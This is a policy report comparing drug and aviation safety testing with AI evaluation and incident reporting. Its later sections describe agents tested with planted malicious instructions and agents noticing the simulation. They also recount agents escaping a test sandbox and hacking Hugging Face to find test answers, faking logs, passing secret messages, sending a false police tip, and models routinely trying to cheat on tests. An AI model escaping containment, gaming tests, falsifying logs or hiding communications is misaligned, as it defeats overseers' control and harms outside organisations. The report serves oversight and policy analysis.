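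Ji and colleagues examined 424 reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while early trials used as a substitute rose from 6% to 39%. Among the thorough studies, those that used the new analysis needed 35 to 67% fewer volunteers, depending on the design.

The United States has reportedly not removed any drug because of this rhythm disturbance since regulators brought in the guidelines, partly because companies now screen out molecules likely to cause it before they reach a human study. In 2010 the FDA had propoxyphene, an opioid painkiller from 1957, taken off the market after the same kind of study in volunteers showed that it disturbed the heart's electrical activity in several ways at ordinary doses.

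### Heparin

Sixteen years passed between the Bethesda case and E14. After contaminated heparin reached patients, regulators had a new test in months.

Heparin, a drug extracted from pig intestines, prevents blood clots. Late in 2007, children on dialysis at a hospital in St. Louis began having sudden allergic reactions. In January 2008 the hospital told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which soon found similar cases in other states. The common factor was heparin from Baxter, which recalled several batches that month and then nearly all its heparin injections. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions, although it could not tell how many heparin had caused.

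The contaminated heparin batches had passed the official test, which measured how well heparin stopped sheep plasma from clotting. The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, also slows clotting. It was much cheaper than heparin, and somebody in the Chinese supply chain had probably added it on purpose. The test was easy to cheat because it was designed to measure the strength of honestly made batches.

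Nuclear magnetic resonance could distinguish heparin from the contaminant. This method places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals from its hydrogen atoms, which depend on the atoms around them. One group of atoms gives a peak at 2.04 on the instrument's scale in heparin and at 2.15 in the contaminant. In March 2008, before the contaminant's structure appeared in a journal, the FDA posted instructions for this method and a second one on its website. Manufacturers and foreign regulators could start testing their stocks at once, and authorities found contaminated heparin in at least eleven countries.

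In June the US Pharmacopeia, a private body whose quality standards for medicines have legal force, made both tests compulsory. In October 2009 it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's effect on a particular clotting protein.

The new tests came quickly because laboratories already owned the instruments and the contaminant was present in large amounts. Regulators had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter, because it had mistaken that plant for another with a similar name.

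### Diethylene glycol

Diethylene glycol, the solvent that killed American patients in 1937, has since killed thousands of people in at least 15 major outbreaks on six continents, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*. Chemists have long been able to detect it, and a basic laboratory can do so with cheap equipment.

Diethylene glycol keeps turning up in medicines because it looks and tastes like glycerin and propylene glycol, the harmless syrups that manufacturers use in liquid medicines, and it costs less than they do. In Panama in 2006, at least 100 people died after a government factory made cough syrup from barrels labelled as glycerin. The barrels had come from China through a trading company in Spain. The traders passed on a certificate of purity under their own names, and nobody who handled the barrels tested the contents.

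The FDA responded in 2007 by advising companies to test every batch of glycerin for the poison, and the US Pharmacopeia later made this part of the basic identity test. These changes protected countries whose regulators could enforce them. In 2022 more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia after taking contaminated syrups, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* reports that samples went to Ghana, France and Switzerland instead.

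Indian companies had made the syrups sold in The Gambia and Uzbekistan. From June 2023 India required a government laboratory to test cough syrup before export, but this rule did not cover syrup for Indian patients. In 2025 at least 20 children in India died after taking a syrup called Coldrif. One batch contained 48.6% diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the usual limit of 0.1%.

Even a crude test would have detected the contamination at that concentration. Perazella (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, blames inconsistent oversight around the world. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* points to regulators with too few resources and presents cheap tests for use outside laboratories. Such tests would help inspectors at a port or a small factory, but they would do less about a manufacturer that does not intend to test or a regulator that never visits.

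### Has reporting made flying safer?

The most quoted evidence comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies set up in the late 1990s. Its members studied past accidents, identified measures that might have prevented them, and agreed to adopt the most promising. The FAA credits the team with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

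Some of this drop may be luck. The team began work soon after a very bad period. In 1996 alone, two crashes, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people. Bad periods tend to be followed by better ones even if nobody does anything. The period measured also ended before a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009. But luck cannot explain why no American passenger airline had another crash on that scale for almost sixteen years afterward.

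Over the same period, airlines also bought newer aircraft and better simulators, and airports installed radar that detects dangerous wind changes. Accident rates also fell in other rich countries, some of which had similar programmes. The team had no comparison group and estimated the benefit of each measure largely by asking experts which past accidents it would have prevented.

The best case is for equipment that warns pilots of rising ground. The FAA first required it in large airliners after the Dulles crash and strengthened the requirement in 2000. The remedy closely matches the cause, and Werfelman quotes the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, who calls the modern version one of the key contributors to the decline in fatal accidents. However, most of the lessons behind it came from crashes. The team began to use large amounts of near-miss data only towards the end of the period,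 so we can infer little from the 83% about the value of voluntary reports.

### Why some reports change a test and others do not

Incident reports have changed tests when scientists could find a way to measure the risk in a laboratory before harm occurred, and when an organization had the power to make everyone use that measurement. The terfenadine and heparin cases met both conditions. Tests changed faster for heparin mainly because the measurement already existed.

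Without such a measurement, a regulator can only ask for bigger trials. In 2007 an analysis of past trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused heart attacks. No quick test could predict whether a drug would do this, so in 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval and a 30% increase afterwards. Meeting the second limit often took trials of thousands of patients over several years. By 2020 these trials had not found the increase in heart attacks that the FDA feared, and some had shown that the drugs protected the heart. The FDA then proposed to drop the requirement.

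The test for diethylene glycol was adequate from the start, and more reports could not improve it. Preventing such outbreaks required inspectors, laboratories and penalties, which a WHO alert cannot supply.

Reports can also pile up with nobody responsible for acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Eagle jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner were within one nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of those occasions they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this data but left the helicopter route where it was until after the collision.

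## How far has AI evaluation built the same foundations?

Heparin manufacturers could adopt a new test within months because laboratories in many countries already owned the same instruments and knew how to compare results. AI evaluation, the systematic testing of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, is much younger. Governments began comparing their evaluation methods only in late 2024.

Many evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluator sends each question to the model, a program or a person marks the replies, and the score is usually the percentage correct. But the score also depends on how the evaluator words the questions, how long the model has to answer, and who or what marks the replies.

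Governments compare these choices mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States founded it in November 2024, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American member. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, says that members have refocused on the science of evaluation. The network has no power to approve or block a model.

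### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so evaluators do not depend on the company to run it. The exercise was therefore a small collaborative trial, like those for drug assays, with the model as the shared sample. The institutes published their scores in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

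| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five points. After exchanging code and reading the model's answers together, they found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. A low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the correction, although the model had not changed. Britain and the United States still differed by 1.6 points, more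 than their combined margin of error of about 0.8, so the agreement was close but perhaps not complete.

The reading test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer the model gave. The scores differed because the teams deliberately chose different instructions. Britain and Singapore both gave basic instructions, but Singapore added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the margin that Britain or the United States reported for its own result. The invented tablet laboratories had the same problem, since each could repeat its own result but not the other's.

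The institutes were measuring different things, so fixing a bug does not close this kind of gap. The British score estimates how well the model does with plain instructions. The American score is closer to the best it can do after elicitation, the evaluators' term for working to bring out a model's abilities. A developer could honestly report either score.

Both benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, and the institutes chose them mainly to practise working together. The comparison still led to a better method about three months later. In the second exercise, the institutes agreed on how to prompt the model in the cybersecurity tests before they started, which shortened the review afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

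### When an AI marks the answers

Safety evaluators often have to judge whether a reply would help somebody commit a crime, which is less clear-cut than marking a maths answer. People are slow at reading thousands of replies, so evaluators often use a second AI model to mark them. The second and third exercises tested how far evaluators can trust that model's marking.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, whose first results the network published in February 2025. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). An AI marker and people at the institutes who knew the language both judged whether each reply was acceptable.

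The AI and human markers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the AI marker accepted the reply because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The reply listed what the test would need and included some legal cautions. The AI marker accepted it, but the human marker did not.

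The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or web search to carry out tasks on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something criminal, while others were innocent but required it to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

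Of the two AI markers used this time, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and tasks had changed. But an agent is probably harder to mark than a single reply, since the marker has to follow a series of actions. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human markers failed these agents because they had started the task, but some AI markers passed them because they had not finished it. One AI marker noted that an agent had begun the harmful task and still recorded an "outright refusal".

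AI markers were usually more lenient than people, which matters more than how often the two disagreed. Suppose people pass 46 runs out of 100, the average for the better of the two agents, and the AI marker disagrees on 24. If it passed all 24 and people failed them, its pass rate will be 70%. If the disagreements are split evenly, its pass rate will be 46% and look accurate, although it got 24 runs wrong.

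All this treats the human marker as correct, much as insulin laboratories treated the shared powder. The powder was the same everywhere, but human markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same reply again, and most languages in the second exercise had few markers. In the third exercise, markers could not always agree whether a task was harmful. They asked, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Local law also affects what counts as harmful. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese replies and found that a question meant to test copyright, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, did not do so in Canada, because the copyright expired there in 2016.

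The pass rate mixed safety with the ability to complete tasks. An agent failed if it stole money, but also if it refused an innocent task or, in some tasks, could not use the tools. Agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks in English because they could not carry them out. An average pass rate of 46% therefore does not mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the other 54% of tasks. A few agents also remarked that the situation was a simulation, and one of them invented a false identity while advising the user to use such exercises responsibly. These agents might behave differently with real tools, so the test's validity is in doubt as well as its scoring.

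### Luck and settings

A second part of the 2025 agent exercise measured how well two open models could hack into practice systems. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the benchmarks Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, with 79 easier ones. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools made a significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, worsened one model's performance and did not affect the other's.

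Luck mattered a good deal. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 39. The result then depends on how the evaluator counts attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, its average score on that task is 30%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Both figures are correct. The first is useful to someone who wants to know whether a tool is dependable, and the second to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying. The drug companies that retested bad batches until they passed relied on the same arithmetic as that attacker. The institutes found that uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts but barely changed after that.

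They also checked whether the models had failed because they ran out of tokens (pieces of words). One model used its full allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance barely improved the score. This result may apply only to the models of the time, because the network's later guidance cites British work in which larger allowances did raise success rates on cyber tasks. Trevan could use his cocaine curve for years, whereas an AI evaluator may have to work out suitable settings again for each generation of models.

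### Who designed and ran the tests

A laboratory that only grades another's results cannot tell whether it would have obtained them itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises, based on the exercises' published reports. Britain and Singapore led part of every exercise and ran models in each. The United States co-led the pilot with them, had a minor role in the second exercise and did not join the third. Australia ran models twice, and Japan, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office once each.

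Canada and Kenya took part in two exercises, and the reports do not record either of them running a model. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them and supplied the marking scheme. Wealth does not explain this division of work, because Canada's role was so similar to Kenya's. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and some members may have preferred the role they had.

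The division still limits how much the exercises can show about reproducibility. Singapore ran the multilingual tests in every language, and only Japan and Australia repeated them, in one language each. AI marking of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya, which knows Kiswahili best, did not control the marking scheme.

### The network's written guidance

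In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build.

Much of the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals with problems the exercises had exposed. It advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring, and why, before they choose a benchmark. They should mark every model by the same rules, but may word the questions differently for each model if they want to see its best performance. They should run each question several times, compare an AI marker's scores with human scores on a representative sample, and report the uncertainty. They should also keep full logs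 and record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

An evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until the score rises, and then reports that score, has partly fitted the instructions to those particular questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final result. With a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final score. InterCode's 79 tasks would leave 16 to 24, and with 20 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more.

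Two careful laboratories could follow all of the network's guidance and still report different scores, because each would choose its own instructions, number of attempts and marker. For instance, the guidance does not limit how often an AI marker may disagree with people. It is therefore more like Good Laboratory Practice than a test method.

Its scope is also narrow, covering only automated tests of what a model can do that use existing evaluations. The network left out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and "propensities" (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also left out tests that need expert judges and studies of how much a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. A regulator worried about weapons or about a model acting against its instructions would want these tests most. Members plan to take up agents next.

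The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. It sets no pass marks like the 10-millisecond limit for the QT interval, so it can help an evaluator measure better but not decide whether a result is good enough.

### Formal standards

Laws and contracts can refer to a formal standard, which gives it more force than guidance. Committees take years to write one, and their work on AI testing is at an early stage.

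In the United States, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". When the network based its July guidance on AI 800-2, it still linked to the January draft. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. In AI 800-3, NIST applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models estimated uncertainty more precisely than the usual calculations.

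NIST also began a pilot project in 2025 called "zero drafts", in which it collects comments, writes a first full draft and gives it to a standards committee as a starting point. Testing was one of the first subjects.

The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. It would cover both benchmarks and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, for systems that produce text from a written prompt. Singapore wants results that different organisations and countries can reproduce and compare, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* also lists methods for interpreting results, which the network left out. The project began in September 2025, according to DIN's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems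 that utilize generative AI*, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed it as newly registered, with a working group's draft. It is planned as a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. In July, ISO and its sister body IEC published *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

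The European Union has linked AI standards to law most closely. Under its AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards for showing compliance were not ready.

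The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to make their evaluations valid and reproducible. These are the right properties to ask for, but the pilot exercise showed how far apart two competent teams' results can be when they have not agreed on a method.

### Sealed test data

AI benchmarks have a problem that insulin assays did not, which evaluators call contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, often from the internet, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may score well because it was trained on them.

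In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers never see. An organisation with unpublished data gives NIST a data set and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models and publishes each one's score with its uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks.

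A sealed data set serves partly as a reference standard, because every model faces the same questions under the same scoring. But the League of Nations could send its insulin powder to any laboratory, whereas secret questions lose their value once copies circulate. Models therefore have to be tested at NIST, which is closer to the old reliance on Frankfurt for Salvarsan. If a single laboratory does all the testing and makes a consistent mistake, nobody else can detect it. An agreement NIST signed in March 2026 may eventually help. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to work with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, on ways to run evaluations while the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential.

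The sealed data also lack an agreed value. Eight units per milligram meant the same thing in Toronto and London, but a score of 70% on NIST's genomics task means nothing outside that task. NIST's *FAQs* warn people not to expect similar results on new data.

A published model with an agreed score would be closer to the powder. Each laboratory would run it before testing a new model and check that it got the agreed score. This check would have revealed Singapore's mistake in the maths test immediately. The network already recommends a loose version, asking evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

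However, this check would not correct a new model's score in the way that the insulin standard corrected for a change in the mice, which affected the batch and the standard equally. The agent exercise suggests that a change in settings does not affect all AI models equally. A higher temperature worsened one model's performance but not the other's, and one model ran out of tokens far more often than the other. A laboratory with unusual settings could get the right score for the published model and still get a very inaccurate one for the new model.

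### Accepting each other's results

The OECD's agreement on chemicals depends on common test methods, Good Laboratory Practice and national inspectors. AI evaluation has early guidance on methods and record-keeping, but no comparable system of inspection. The network does not oblige member governments to accept one another's evaluations.

Members have not settled what an evaluation report should contain. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed that evaluators should disclose enough for others to repeat their work, but could not agree how flexible a report template should be. Complete openness is also risky when a test concerns biological weapons or hacking. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous details. Under that approach, a foreign regulator would have to rely on some tests whose contents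 it could not see.

China is outside the network, and NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims in joining it. But China does take part in the ISO committee considering Singapore's proposal. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (November 2026) reported that China, with several other countries, had drafted its own international standard on handling risks from generative AI, such as deepfakes and deliberately corrupted models.

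## Do AI incidents lead to better tests?

The members of the international network improved their evaluations by comparing results. Aviation and medicine also learned from failures in service, usually because somebody had a duty or a good reason to report them. AI developers have had a duty to report failures only since August 2025, when the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect. California's SB 53 followed on 1 January 2026.

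### Who has to report what

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
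- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

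Only the deception clause can apply before anybody has come to harm.

From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but will define incidents in essentially the same way, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for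 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
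| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required |
| Lessons for other developers | No duty to share; an anonymised yearly summary for lawmakers and the governor from 2027 | No routine duty to share |

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

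At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had analyzed that clause in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They were most doubtful that an incident with so little damage showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

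The evidence on deception came in late August, after the state had given its view. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. The clause may therefore have come closer to applying than it seemed in July, although the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. A developer may have to finish an investigation before it knows whether it must report to the state. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

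An early version of SB 53 required companies to report hacking incidents more generally, but lawmakers narrowed the bill, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that the final version requires this only when somebody is physically harmed. Governor Newsom's office says the law "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

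A lower reporting threshold would not have produced much information anyway, because a report to California has to contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this breach but that companies may not have to report the next one. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers also think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

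The AI Office has gone further than California. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

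No one was required to carry out an independent investigation. OpenAI let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. An air accident investigator would want to ask those questions. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted in its own account that it could have reacted sooner.

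Officials have since used general powers to seek more information. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions and complained that it had "redacted many important details" (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Such inquiries may establish who was at fault, but they are not designed to show other developers how to test more safely.

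### What GovAI would change

Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, used the breach to argue for new rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief of 18 September 2026. Two of its seven recommendations would settle whether companies must report an event like this, by requiring developers to report near misses and to report incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

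The brief also calls for independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, and for rules on which data developers must keep for investigators. American toxicology laboratories have had to keep their raw data since the 1970s for a similar reason. Kara also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent was attacking it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was for another five days.

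The remaining recommendations cover what happens after a company reports an incident. Governments would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly, similar to the limited immunity American pilots get by reporting to NASA. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, officials would check that they had done so, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

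Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, says in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) that the worst outcome of stricter rules would be companies hiding weaknesses because a report might bring automatic punishment or a shutdown. The safe harbour is meant to address this, but it may be harder to design for AI than for aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of thousands and can stay anonymous, while so few companies build the most capable models that anyone who knows the industry could probably guess which one sent in a given report.

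A reporting rule also needs to define which near misses count. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted, developers would send thousands of reports, and those that test most would look the most dangerous. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that a company which must report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to assess less. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise their reports on unreleased models. Counting only cases in which a model got past a barrier would be simpler to apply, but it would miss attempts that failed by luck.

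### What developers changed

Incidents have already changed how two developers run their tests. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to notice and tell the police. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

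The dates suggest that each company learned mainly from its own failures. Anthropic knew about the Hugging Face breach from 21 July. Ten days later it disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. Another ten weeks passed before it cut off live access across its evaluations. OpenAI had its September incident two months after announcing the first breach. The difficulty of containing capable agents may explain some of this delay, but closed networks were already a familiar idea in computer security.

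Lessons could spread through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exchange information about threats. But outsiders cannot see whether members tell each other about faulty tests there, and developers such as xAI and the Chinese companies do not belong. Outside evaluators could also carry lessons between the companies they inspect. However, Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what such evaluators may do with their findings, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*, a Turkish article.

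Disclosure of incidents is uneven too. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

No standard requires other developers to follow Anthropic and OpenAI. In late September the two companies, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement. The two companies' changes also affect where a test runs more than what it measures. Removing internet access may make some tests less informative, because agents that will use real websites after release must now be tested on imitations,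 and the output of a few agents in the international network's exercise mentioned the simulation.

### Counting incidents from the news

Two public databases are meant to cover AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's separate monitor recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 a month. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports these figures from Stanford University's AI Index.

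At 300 incidents a month, the OECD's monitor would count 3,600 in a year, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of that gap must come from different criteria for what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count is also hard to interpret, since more people used AI in 2025 and more journalists wrote about it.

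Both databases rely heavily on news reports, so they record events that somebody noticed and a journalist thought worth covering. A deepfake of a politician is more likely to be included than a model's escape from a test environment that does no damage, which companies usually don't make public. In late July 2026, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach, it and Anthropic were still the only developers known to have disclosed containment failures. KQED noted that other developers could have had failures without disclosing them.

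A news story about a chatbot failure often leaves out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and how many people used it without trouble. An evaluator could get an idea for a new test from such a story, but would struggle to reproduce the failure or say how common it is. Reports about medicines have similar gaps, but they normally name the drug, the reaction and what else the patient was taking, so analysts can compare them.

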